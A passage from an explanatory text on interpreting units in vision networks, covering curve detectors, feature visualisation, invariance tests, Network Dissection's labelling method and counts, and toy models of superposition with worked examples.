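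Mixed3a has detectors for triangles and small circles, some of which respond to eyes. Mixed3b adds detectors for spirals, S-shapes, crude heads and fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a head. Many other mixed3b units are hard to describe neatly, including some that seem close to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things. Automatic labels are unreliable at this depth. One method matched a mixed3b unit to cats, although the unit appears to detect left-facing whiskers.

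### AlexNet's conv3

Units in the third layer of AlexNet respond to a similar range of patterns. In the top patches that Zeiler and Fergus collected from their modified AlexNet, one conv3 unit responds to mesh patterns and another to text. A unit that responds to text may be detecting only a texture, since lines of text are rows of small, high-contrast strokes.

MIT CSAIL lists automatic labels for 110 of the 384 conv3 units (29%) in an AlexNet-type network, compared with 14% of the conv1 units. Many of the 40 different conv3 labels are textures, such as "honeycombed", "lacelike", "striped" and "woven", but others are colours and a few are objects, such as "tree".

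These labels are only weak evidence of what a unit responds to. A unit needs an overlap of just 4% with the labelled regions to get a label, and one of the better matches, a "honeycombed" unit, reaches 9%. The 274 unlabelled units are not necessarily hard to interpret, since a curve detector may get no label, or a misleading one, if the vocabulary has no word for curves.

Neuroscientists who compared AlexNet with the primate visual system found that units in AlexNet's third layer differ in their sensitivity to flat and solid shape. Describing the layer only in terms of textures and outlines may therefore miss part of what it represents.

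### Curve detectors

The curve detectors in mixed3b are among the most thoroughly tested units in any network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them for *Curve Detectors* because they are only slightly more complex than edge detectors, are a few layers away from the pixels, and respond to something easy to draw. The team expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Because they chose the family for its convenience, their success doesn't show that a typical mixed3b unit, or a typical high-variance one, is equally readable.

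#### Responses to photographs

Unit 379 was studied most closely. It fires in 11% of cases on ImageNet, and its average value before the ReLU is about −200. Its positive values follow an exponential distribution, so strong responses are rare.

Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. The sample had the same number of images from each 100-wide range of activation, because a random sample would have included hardly any strong responses. He sorted them into four groups: curves similar to the unit's synthetic image, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. The groups separated well by activation. Strong responses came from clear curves, weak responses often came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and the most negative values came from curves at the wrong orientation.

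Many images without an obvious curve also activated unit 379. To find out why, the team multiplied each activation in mixed3a by its weight on the unit and synthesised an image from the products. The synthesised images often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and the team suggested that the unit was better than a person at detecting them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the unit's weights are arranged to pick out a curve, so the synthesised image may look curved even when the photograph is not. The method is more convincing for strong responses. Many of the images that activate the unit most are clocks, and the method shows that the unit responds to the curved rim rather than to another part of the clock.

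Cammarata and colleagues did not report what share of all curves the unit detects, because even a small labelling error would distort the answer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 image patches contain clear curves and activate the unit strongly, while 8,900 leave it at zero. If a person wrongly labels 1% of those 8,900 patches, or 89, as curves, a perfect detector will appear to find only 10 of 99 curves.

Measuring how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation gives strong responses more weight than counting images does. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. This supports the reading that the unit detects curves, but the other 45% came from images that a person did not label as either, and it is uncertain how much of that is labelling error.

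Variance gives strong responses even more weight than the mean does. In an exponential distribution, about 5% of the positive values are more than three times the average positive value. These values contribute 20% of the mean but 42% of the mean square, which makes up most of this unit's variance. If curves dominate the strong responses, as the labels suggest, they account for a larger share of the unit's variance than of its mean. The top patches are therefore a reasonable guide to why a unit like this one has high variance.

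#### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Next, the team rotated photographs that activated a curve detector and plotted the whole family's activations against angle to get tuning curves. Each unit's curve had a bell-shaped peak around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fell, another's rose.

The ten units leave some gaps, and other units that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill them. Gorton fitted a sparse autoencoder with eight directions for every unit in mixed3b and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps. Studying the ten units, even carefully, therefore gives an incomplete list of the curves the layer can detect.

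The team also drew their own curves, because photographs aren't labelled with the radius of each curve. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Tests with the drawings confirmed that the units tolerate a wide range of radii and respond similarly when the colour changes or the shape is filled in. One weakness was that a barely visible change in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

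A curve contains edges at several orientations, so the unit might respond to any shape with the right edges. The team tested this with angles made of two straight lines. The unit responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. Its maximum response rose step by step as the corner became rounder. Straight edges therefore contribute to the response, but an arc activates the unit more than an angle does.

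#### Rebuilding the units by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) uses the network's weights to explain how it builds curve detectors out of lines and edges. The team then applied the same ideas to write the weights of a small network by hand. This hand-written network's responses to drawn curves approximate those of the trained units across a range of radii and orientations.

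The hand-built network is unlikely to pass this test by accident, because it contains only what the researchers thought was necessary. The test also gives evidence about the mechanism, which photographs and drawings can't provide because two different mechanisms could respond to the same curves. However, the match is approximate, and agreement on clean drawings does not guarantee agreement on cluttered photographs.

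#### Curves before and after mixed3b

Curve detectors appear in four consecutive layers. Some in conv2d2 prefer several small nested arcs. They also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, as do the curve detectors in mixed3a. This weak response is gone by mixed3b.

In mixed4a, some units become difficult to classify as shape or object detectors. Unit 406 seems to respond to upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Its top patches show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues therefore describe it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, which explains all of its preferred angles, but they acknowledge that the choice of description is partly subjective.

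The synthetic images for curve detectors also show short lines sticking out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Similar lines appear in the images for line detectors, and for curve detectors in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. Curve detectors are among the best-understood middle-layer units, but there is still no agreed explanation for this feature. The lines may reflect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or they may be a side effect of how the network builds the detector.

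### Unit 143: from a dog's head to fur

Researchers will never study most units for months, but they can learn a lot about a unit from a few images. In *Feature Visualization*, unit 143 of mixed4a first looked like a detector for the top of a dog's head, but a few images were enough to show that it responds to fur.

If the unit detected dogs' heads, it should respond less to images without eyes and less to fur that curves upward. The diverse images show that it does neither, and a dog-head detector would have no obvious reason to respond to the fur-like spoon in one of the top patches.

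Some of the diverse images in this example lack eyes. If one of them activates the unit about as strongly as an image with eyes does, the unit does not need eyes. The presence of eyes in an image is much weaker evidence that the unit needs them, because the optimizer might have added them to make the batch more varied or to raise the activation slightly. Diverse images are therefore most useful for finding parts that can disappear without much loss of activation. This requires checking the activation of each image, since the diversity term may have lowered it.

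The spoon matches fur in both colour and texture, so the unit might depend on either. To test this, a researcher could turn a patch of brown fur blue while keeping its brightness pattern, and separately blur the original patch until only the brown remained. If the blue fur activates the unit and the brown blur does not, texture matters more than colour.

Some varied batches broaden the first reading of a unit without overturning it. For unit 97 in the same layer, the batch showed four different patterns, all of them curvy.

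### The set of inputs a unit treats alike

Diverse images are useful because a unit's best input only partly describes it. Two units can have the same best input but very different invariances, which are changes to the input that leave a unit's activation nearly the same. For example, curve detectors are largely invariant to colour, and complex Gabor units are largely invariant to the phase of a striped pattern.

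Ordinary activation maximization finds only the best input, even when others are almost as good. Cadena and colleagues illustrated this with a model of a complex cell whose response to stripes stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase. They ran the optimization six times, starting from different noise, and four of the runs produced the same best image.

To find the rest, they optimized a batch of images together:

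objective = sum of activations + α × naturalness + λ × smallest distance between any two images

Here naturalness is the log-probability of the images under a model trained on small photographs, and α and λ set the strength of the two added terms. Cadena and colleagues measured the distance between two images by comparing the activations each produces in the preceding convolutional layer.

The smallest distance between images works better than the average distance. Suppose six images of stripes form two groups of three, with the same phase within each group and half a cycle between the groups. The average phase difference between pairs is 108°, the same as for six images spaced evenly at 60°. The smallest difference is 0° for the grouped images and 60° for the evenly spaced ones, so only the smallest difference is higher when the images cover the full range of phases.

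In one study of VGG-19, researchers generated a set of images for each unit and increased λ, the weight on differences between the images, as far as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In conv3_1, whose receptive field is 24 pixels wide, the smallest distance between images grew at least twofold for every unit, and up to a hundredfold for some. Units in a network with random weights allowed much less variation, so most of the invariance comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

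The units range from those that respond to texture to those that respond to shape. One unit near the texture end responds to a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour, regardless of the lines' position or rotation. A unit near the shape end responds to a circular pattern of varying size and colour, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

Cadena and colleagues measured these properties with two scores. For shift invariance, they optimized an image twice as wide as the receptive field, so that its many possible crops activated the unit as strongly as possible on average. The score is

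shift invariance = mean activation of the crops ÷ mean activation of the diverse images

If the diverse images average 10 and the crops average 9, the score is 0.9, and the unit hardly depends on position. A score of 0.3 suggests that the unit needs a particular arrangement.

To test for tolerance to small deformations, they averaged the pixels of two diverse images, restored the usual contrast, and measured the unit's response to the blend. They did this for all 15 pairs from a set of six images. Blending two textures tends to destroy both, but a circle survives if both images show it in the same place.

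Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, especially in VGG-19's third block of convolutional layers. Within that block, deeper layers were less shift-invariant. The block's layers have receptive fields of 24 to 48 pixels, between those of conv2d2 and mixed3a, so the trend suggests that position and arrangement begin to matter more around the start of the middle layers.

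The same trend may not hold in other networks. Cadena and colleagues found almost no units in ResNet-50 that responded to a texture regardless of its position, even though its receptive fields were similar in size to those in VGG-19 and both networks were trained on ImageNet. Most ResNet-50 units tolerated small deformations instead.

The distance measure may also cause the method to miss invariances that an earlier layer has already produced. If two images look different to a person but produce the same activations in the preceding layer, their distance is zero, so the optimization does not reward including both.

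Later work with drawn stimuli, such as the curve experiments, complements this approach. Drawings test only the changes a researcher thinks of, but they measure the effect of each one precisely. In March 2026, the Bernstein Network, an association for computational neuroscience, reported on single visual neurons whose receptive fields have two parts. One part responds to a texture and the other only to a precise arrangement of patterns, and the two parts respond best to different levels of detail. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, researchers discovered these cells with the help of computer models of mouse neurons. The finding concerns mice, but a unit in an artificial network could be divided in the same way, and a single score for its whole receptive field would then hide both parts.

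### Telling a texture from a shape

The shift test needs a new optimized image for every unit. A check that needs less computation is to cut a top patch into square tiles, shuffle them, and measure the unit's activation again. For a mixed3b unit with a receptive field 91 pixels wide, a 4 × 4 grid gives tiles of about 23 pixels. Shuffling them breaks up an arc that crosses the whole patch but keeps a mesh that repeats every 6 pixels intact within each tile. If unit 143 detects fur, shuffling a patch of fur should reduce its activation only moderately, while shuffling a patch of a clock face should greatly reduce a curve detector's activation.

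Tiles smaller than one repeat of a texture destroy the texture as well as the shape, and very large tiles may leave a small shape intact, so it is best to try several sizes. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, which can activate some units and suppress others. This effect can be estimated by shuffling the tiles of patches that barely activated the unit. If the unit's activation rises, the new edges are responsible.

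A large drop in activation is also ambiguous if the texture has a direction, as parted fur does. Moving a tile without rotating it keeps the direction of the hairs but breaks up the parting. Shifting the whole patch by a few pixels helps to show whether the unit needs a parting in a certain place or only hairs in a certain direction, because only the first kind of unit should lose activation.

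## Late layers: object parts and whole objects

From mixed4b onwards, the receptive field in InceptionV1 is wider than the input image, so a unit near the centre can respond to a whole animal or vehicle. Many late units still respond only to a part, such as a snout or a wheel. Both kinds of unit are easier to count than curve detectors, because large collections of photographs already have labels for parts and objects.

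### Snouts, wheels, dogs and trains

Some units in mixed3a already respond to eyes, but larger parts appear later. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) gave units automatic labels and compared them with descriptions written by people. Their conv4 examples from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet include a unit labelled "muzzle", which people described as "animal face". The conv5 examples are a wheel unit, a leg unit and a unit labelled "cat", which people described as "animal faces".

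An AlexNet trained on scenes has conv5 units for beds, cars and mountains. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues also show units for heads, castles, lamps and stairways, as well as units from a GoogLeNet (the same design as InceptionV1) trained on scenes. The GoogLeNet layer equivalent to mixed4e has units for houses, dogs, plants and airplanes, and the layer equivalent to mixed5b has two for trains. Some of these units respond to more than their labels suggest. One "dog" unit also responds to horses, and one "airplane" unit responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

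A unit can respond to an object in several poses by adding up the outputs of units that each respond to one pose. Suppose a dog unit has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 on both a left-facing and a right-facing head unit. If a head brings one of them to 3 and leaves the other at 0, the dog unit outputs 2. The two inputs don't have to be related for this to work, and one unit in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars.

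Unit 9 in InceptionV1's mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball. A batch of images made with the diversity term shows different types but doesn't separate them cleanly. *Feature Visualization* notes that one might want to separate soccer balls from golf and tennis balls. Grouping real photographs can separate the types more naturally.

### Network Dissection step by step

Network Dissection treats each unit as a tool for outlining one kind of thing in photographs and measures how well it does so. The photographs come from Broden, which merges five older datasets. Broden has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to slides on the method by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017). The concepts include 584 objects and 234 parts, but only 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while texture and scene labels cover the whole image.

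For each unit, the procedure is:

1. Run all the images through the network and find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. In AlexNet's conv5, with 169 positions per image, about 53,500 of 10.7 million values lie above this threshold.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image. Each value goes at the centre of its receptive field, and bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between.
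3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled region for each concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is

IoU = pixels in both the mask and the region ÷ pixels in at least one of them

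Suppose a mask covers 1,000 pixels, a labelled dog covers 3,000, and the two overlap on 400. Together they cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.11.

The published score adds up the pixels over many images before dividing. If the unit also marks 500 pixels in a second image without a dog, and marks nothing in a third image with a 3,000-pixel dog, the score becomes 400 ÷ 7,100, or 0.06. Images with no labels of the relevant type don't count, so an image in which nobody labelled any parts can't affect a unit's score for "leg".

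The 0.04 threshold is low. If the mask and the labelled region have the same total area, they need to share only about 8% of it. A mask that lies entirely inside a region 25 times its size also scores 0.04. A unit that scores just above the threshold for dogs could therefore be one that marks mostly areas outside dogs, or one that marks only dogs' muzzles.

The choice of 0.5% also affects which labels are possible. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, so a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.04 for any colour that covers more than 12.5% of them. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found that with larger masks, more units matched general labels such as colours and textures. With a loose threshold, a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both matched "brown" best. With masks smaller than 0.5%, fewer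 objects were identified.

### Counts by layer

The same 2017 work gives detailed counts for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. The counts by type are based on descriptions that people wrote and other raters confirmed. The last two rows give the share of raters' votes agreeing that a phrase described most of a unit's top patches.

| AlexNet trained on Places205 (2017) | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
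|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Approval of human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
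| Approval of automatic labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colour units fall from 38% of conv1 to 5% of conv5, while object units rise from 2% to 45%. The share of units with a confirmed description also rises, from 59% to 76%, with a dip in conv2. Late units in this network are therefore easier to describe than early ones, although early units are easier to check against their weights.

Object units increase most sharply between conv2 and conv3, from 9% to 28% of the layer. This may be earlier than expected for whole objects because "object" here includes sky, grass and trees, which a unit can often detect from colour or texture alone. The two object units in conv1 probably respond to things of this kind.

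The counts also give a baseline for a high-variance list. If variance were unrelated to what a unit responds to, about 9 of the 20 highest-variance units in conv5 would be object units. A list based on random positions would probably include more units for sky and road than for lamps.

Several units often share a label. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, Zhou and colleagues count 81 object detectors among the 256 conv5 units, but these detect only 40 different objects. Two respond to mountains, for example, with scores of 0.13 and 0.11. Researchers usually compare networks by the number of different concepts their units detect, which they call the number of unique detectors.

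In VGG-16, units match parts and objects at slightly different depths. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained on Places365, another scene dataset. Units in its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, match 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, they match 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of concepts, not units, so they aren't directly comparable with the AlexNet table.

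The 2020 version of the method also uses a larger mask, covering the top 1% of positions, and a list of 1,825 concepts. It keeps the 4% threshold for IoU. The regions come from a segmentation network instead of human labels, so researchers can use any photographs. But that network makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU is 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit's IoU could be lowered where the unit responds correctly but the segmentation is wrong.

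### ImageNet or Places

Training on scenes produces more object detectors than training on ImageNet, even though ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and the scene labels don't name any. This may be because recognising a scene depends on finding the objects in it. In their 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues removed labelled objects from scene photographs for as long as the network still classified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms, and the bookcase in 96% of the bookstores, so a unit that detects beds is useful to such a network. A network trained on ImageNet has to tell similar animals apart, and detecting parts such as heads may be more useful for that.

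Zhou and colleagues asked people to describe each unit from the 60 images that activated it most strongly, and to sort the descriptions into six types. The ImageNet network had more units for colours, simple elements and object parts than the Places network, and fewer for objects and scenes. Its object-part units were most common around conv4. *Places* (2016) reports a similar difference in pool5, where the ImageNet network has more units for the heads of dogs and people, and the Places network has more for beds, chairs and buildings.

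The difference develops gradually with depth. Zhou and colleagues also ran both networks on about 200,000 images, roughly half from ImageNet and half showing scenes. For each layer, they picked the 100 images with the highest average activation.

| AlexNet trained on | ImageNet | Places |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs among the top 100, pool2 | 55% | 47% |
| ImageNet photographs among the top 100, fc7 | 78% | 24% |
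| Types of unit that are more common | Colours, simple elements, parts | Objects, scenes |
| Examples in conv5 | Wheels, legs, animal faces | Beds, cars, mountains |
| conv5 units that keep their concept after retraining on the other kind of data | 139 of 256 | 135 of 256 |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues continued training a finished network on the other kind of data. When an ImageNet network learned scenes, a unit for white dogs became a waterfall unit, and two other dog units began responding to horses and cows. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 switched to something similar in shape, 31 to something similar in texture and 18 to something similar in colour. A unit's new role thus often builds on the visual patterns it already responded to.

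The training task, as well as the photographs, affects which detectors a network learns. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues also examined networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving image puzzles or predicting sounds. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour units, which is unsurprising because its input had no colour. A ResNet-18 trained to help write captions had many object detectors.

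Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Batch normalization seemed to reduce the number considerably, as did randomly rotating the axes of a layer. Tripling the width of AlexNet's conv5 to 768 units increased the number of unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units made little difference.

The ranking of Places above ImageNet depends partly on how researchers count detectors. A hundred different dog units would count as one unique detector if they all matched Broden's "dog" label. Broden also draws heavily on scene photographs, which probably helps networks trained on scenes. However, participants in the 2014 study could label units in their own words, and they still found more object units in the Places network. It is therefore fairly certain that Places ranks higher, but less certain by how much.

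### Newer networks

Among the architectures tested in 2017, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking favors wide layers, because more units have more chances to match a concept. VGG ranks first in unique detectors per unit.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives unit counts for ResNet50v2, a variant of ResNet-50. The variant's last layer has 146 units for dogs, 34 for insects, 32 for food and 31 for birds. Compared with ResNet-50, it has more units for high-level concepts such as animals and fewer for animal parts. Lower layers have relatively more colour and texture units, so the trend with depth is the same as in AlexNet.

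These labels come from comparing units with short phrases through text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The method does not check whether a unit marks the right pixels, so the 2025 counts and the AlexNet counts measure different things. The large number of dog units is still plausible because ImageNet contains many dog breeds.

### How well the detectors detect

Unit 150 in VGG-16's conv5_3 layer responds to airplanes, although the Places365 labels used to train the network include airfields and runways but not airplanes. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane categories. They classified an image as an airplane when the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the share of airplane images accepted and the share of other images rejected.

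This is good evidence that the unit responds to airplanes beyond its training photographs. But if both shares are 85.6%, then in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category, the test would accept about 1.7 airplanes and 144 other things. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more airplanes.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that most units called object detectors don't deserve the name. They recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The most selective units failed to respond to many images of their preferred category, responded to many images of other categories, or both. Units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors did no better.

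Their objection applies to top patches. An earlier definition counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 strongest images showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues had about 720 photographs per category on average, so even if all 60 came from one category, they would be only about 8% of it, and the unit might barely respond to the rest.

The AlexNet comparison is somewhat harsh because it uses ImageNet's own categories. For example, a perfect detector for dogs' faces would have a high false-alarm rate for any single breed. Gale and colleagues make a strong case that units don't each represent one ImageNet category, but a weaker case that units don't represent broader concepts. It is still usually safer to say that a unit "responds strongly to airplanes" than that it "detects airplanes".

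### Context in the top patches

The receptive field in VGG-16's conv5_3 is 196 pixels wide, and the input is 224. Cropping to the receptive field removes little, so the top patches of a bed unit will show most of a bedroom, with lamps, pillows and curtains. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (2018), which labels patches automatically, uses only layers 5 to 7 of VGG-16 because patches from the last layers included most of the image and showed too many attributes for a single label.

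Masks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Adjacent positions in the conv5_3 map are 16 pixels apart in the image, so an enlarged map can highlight a fairly small area. The highlight shows where the map is high, but the pixels responsible could lie anywhere in the 196-pixel field around it. A unit might have a high value in the middle of a bed partly because there is a lamp beside it.

Cropping the patches to the smaller receptive field that Zhou and colleagues measured can help. At pool5 in their ImageNet network, such a crop keeps only about 13% of the theoretical field's area. The measured width varies a good deal between units, so measuring it for the unit being studied is better than using the average.

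### Only the concepts on the list

Network Dissection can label a unit only with a concept from its list. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit for the corner of a room would score badly because the Broden dataset has no such label. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would also score badly against "chair", because it covers so little of each chair. The method would leave both units unlabelled, although a person might see at once what they respond to.

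A unit can also get the wrong label when the right one is missing. In the conv4 layer of the Places-trained AlexNet, one unit has the automatic label "crosswalk", but people described it as responding to horizontal lines. Another is labelled "chequered", but people saw windows. Either description of the second unit could be right, since many windows form a chequered pattern. Testing the unit on a picture of a chequered tablecloth would help decide between them.

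*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed the 4% threshold, while as many as 37 units match "airplane". The low fraction is a fair criticism of claims that most units represent human concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining units are unreadable.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) illustrates this with directions, rather than single units, in EfficientNet, a newer network. Some of the directions have an IoU below 0.04 for every concept on the list but look coherent in example images, though that judgement is less objective than an IoU score. So it is worth checking the top patches of an unlabelled high-variance unit before concluding that it has no clear meaning.

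## Superposition and units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, all of which appear in its diverse images in *Feature Visualization*. The unit is hard to name because it seems to detect cats and foxes as well as cars. *Feature Visualization* takes such cases as a sign that single units may not be the right pieces for understanding a network.

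A unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so the features have to share units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a cat's face. Unit 55 can be polysemantic even if superposition is not the cause.

The inputs that a unit responds to may also only seem unrelated, because a reader has missed what they have in common. This could easily happen with the mixed3a units that respond to an absence of colour. Similarly, unit 55 might respond to two round, shiny shapes side by side, which could be eyes or headlights. Covering the headlights in a few car photographs would test this explanation, which would be wrong if the response barely changed.

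### The argument for superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explains why a network might use one unit for several unrelated features. Photographs contain far more kinds of thing than a layer has units. AlexNet's conv5, for example, has 256 units, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories, each with its own parts and textures. But a single photograph contains only a few of these things, so the features are sparse. If two features hardly ever appear together, they can share a unit and will seldom interfere with each other. The occasional error may hurt the network's performance less than leaving one of the features out.

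In the smallest example, one unit stores two features, say a cat's face and a car. The unit takes the value 1 for a cat, −1 for a car and 0 for neither. A later step recovers the cat as ReLU(value) and the car as ReLU(−value). If both are present, their values cancel and both readings are wrongly 0.

Suppose each feature is present in 5% of images, independently of the other. Both are present in 0.25% of images, so the average squared error, added over the two features, is 0.005. If the unit stored only the cat and the car's reading were always zero, the error would be 0.05, ten times as much. In general the errors are

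shared unit: 2p²

unit reserved for one feature: p

where p is the probability that a feature is present. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through this case and show that the ReLU is essential to it. Without one, no weighting of the unit's value can account for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

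The toy model of Elhage and colleagues works the same way with more features and units. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the units' activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. The network reads each feature back as

reading = ReLU(activations projected onto the feature's direction + bias)

Training adjusts the directions and biases to make the readings match the original features. As the features became sparser, the trained networks stored more features than they had units. Some features got their own dimension, others shared dimensions, and the networks dropped the rest.

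The directions often formed regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls some of this "too elegant to be true" and says it is probably partly specific to the toy model. That caution seems right. Shi and colleagues report that a model trained with a different objective forms one large shared block instead of small shapes, and that features that tend to occur together form clusters and cycles.

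*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) connects superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements. It also treats the toy models as proof that superposition happens in at least some situations. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) attributes to Olah and colleagues the related suggestion that a network can fit in more features by spreading each one over several units instead of giving it its own unit.

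### Five features in two units

A pentagon shows how features sharing units would affect what a person sees in top patches. Five features have directions of length 1 in the plane of two units, each 72 degrees from the next. Each feature's effect on unit 1 is the cosine of its angle, and its effect on unit 2 is the sine.

| Feature present | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
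| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 also responds to features 2 and 5, but its top patches make it look as if it responds only to feature 1. Without feature 1, it reaches at most 0.62, when features 2 and 5 are both present, so every stronger response involves feature 1. Some of the top patches will also contain feature 2 or 5, since each adds 0.31, but a reader would probably take these for background, like the branch under the bird. If each feature is present in 5% of images, about 63% of the images that give unit 1 a positive value do not contain feature 1.

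Unit 2 looks mixed. At their usual strengths, feature 2 gives 0.95 and feature 3 gives 0.59. But real features vary in strength, and an example of feature 3 at 1.7 times its usual strength would give 1.0. If feature 2 is a cat's face and feature 3 is a car body, the top patches will contain both, much like those of unit 55.

The two units differ only because of how the pentagon is oriented. If all five directions rotate by 36 degrees, unit 1's responses become 0.81, −0.31, −1.00, −0.31 and 0.81, and it responds equally to two features. The angles between the features stay the same, so the layer stores them just as well. A clean set of top patches is therefore poor evidence that a unit is dedicated to a single feature.

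#### Reading the features back

When only feature 1 is present, projecting the activations onto the five directions gives 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four values are interference from the overlap between directions. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU sets those four to zero, but also reduces feature 1 from 1.00 to 0.69.

The network also recovers two neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, correctly. It fails when features 1 and 3 occur together, because their directions add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2. The network then outputs feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two that are present. If each feature is present in 5% of images, such failures affect about 1% of images. A layer that used each of its two units for one feature and dropped the other three would fail on 14%.

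Some different mixtures of features land on the same point, so no readout can tell them apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with red, green and blue as three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red, with only one third of full red, lands on the same point as a salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each point has only one possible mixture.

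This is why the argument only works if features are sparse. In the same paper, if the directions are well chosen, the number of features that can be present together and still be identified, whatever the combination, grows roughly with the square root of the number of units. For typical random combinations of features, it can grow almost in proportion to the number of units.

The pentagon leaves out the ReLU that a convolutional network applies to the units themselves. With a ReLU, feature 4 would leave both units at zero, and feature 5 would give (0.31, 0), the same output as a weak feature 1. A ReLU layer can still store overlapping features, for example by giving each one its own combination of several positive units. But it cannot use this symmetrical arrangement, so the pentagon illustrates the problem for someone reading top patches more than it describes a real layer.

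### Why a mixed unit can have high variance

Before the ReLU, a unit in the toy model is a weighted sum of features:

unit = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w₅ × feature 5

If each feature has strength 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0, it contributes w² × p(1 − p) to the unit's variance, like any on-or-off response of height w. The contributions of independent features add up, so

variance of the unit = p(1 − p) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₅²)

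Unit 1's squared weights are 1.00, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.10, which add up to 2.5. Unit 2's also add up to 2.5, so each unit has a variance of 2.5p(1 − p). A unit that responds to only one feature, with weight 1, has a variance of p(1 − p). When p is 5%, the variance is 0.119 for each mixed unit and 0.048 for the clean one.

If all three units are in one layer and the clean unit stores a sixth feature, a ranking by variance lists the two mixed units first. High variance can therefore indicate that several features share a unit, rather than that the unit has a single important role.

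Unit 1's top patches would also explain its variance rank poorly. Feature 1 contributes 40% of the variance, while features 3 and 4 contribute 52% but never appear alone among the strongest responses because they lower the unit's value. Principal components would not help either, because every direction in the plane has the same variance, 2.5p(1 − p), so variance does not distinguish the five directions that carry features.

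All of this is a toy result, and three of its assumptions matter a good deal.

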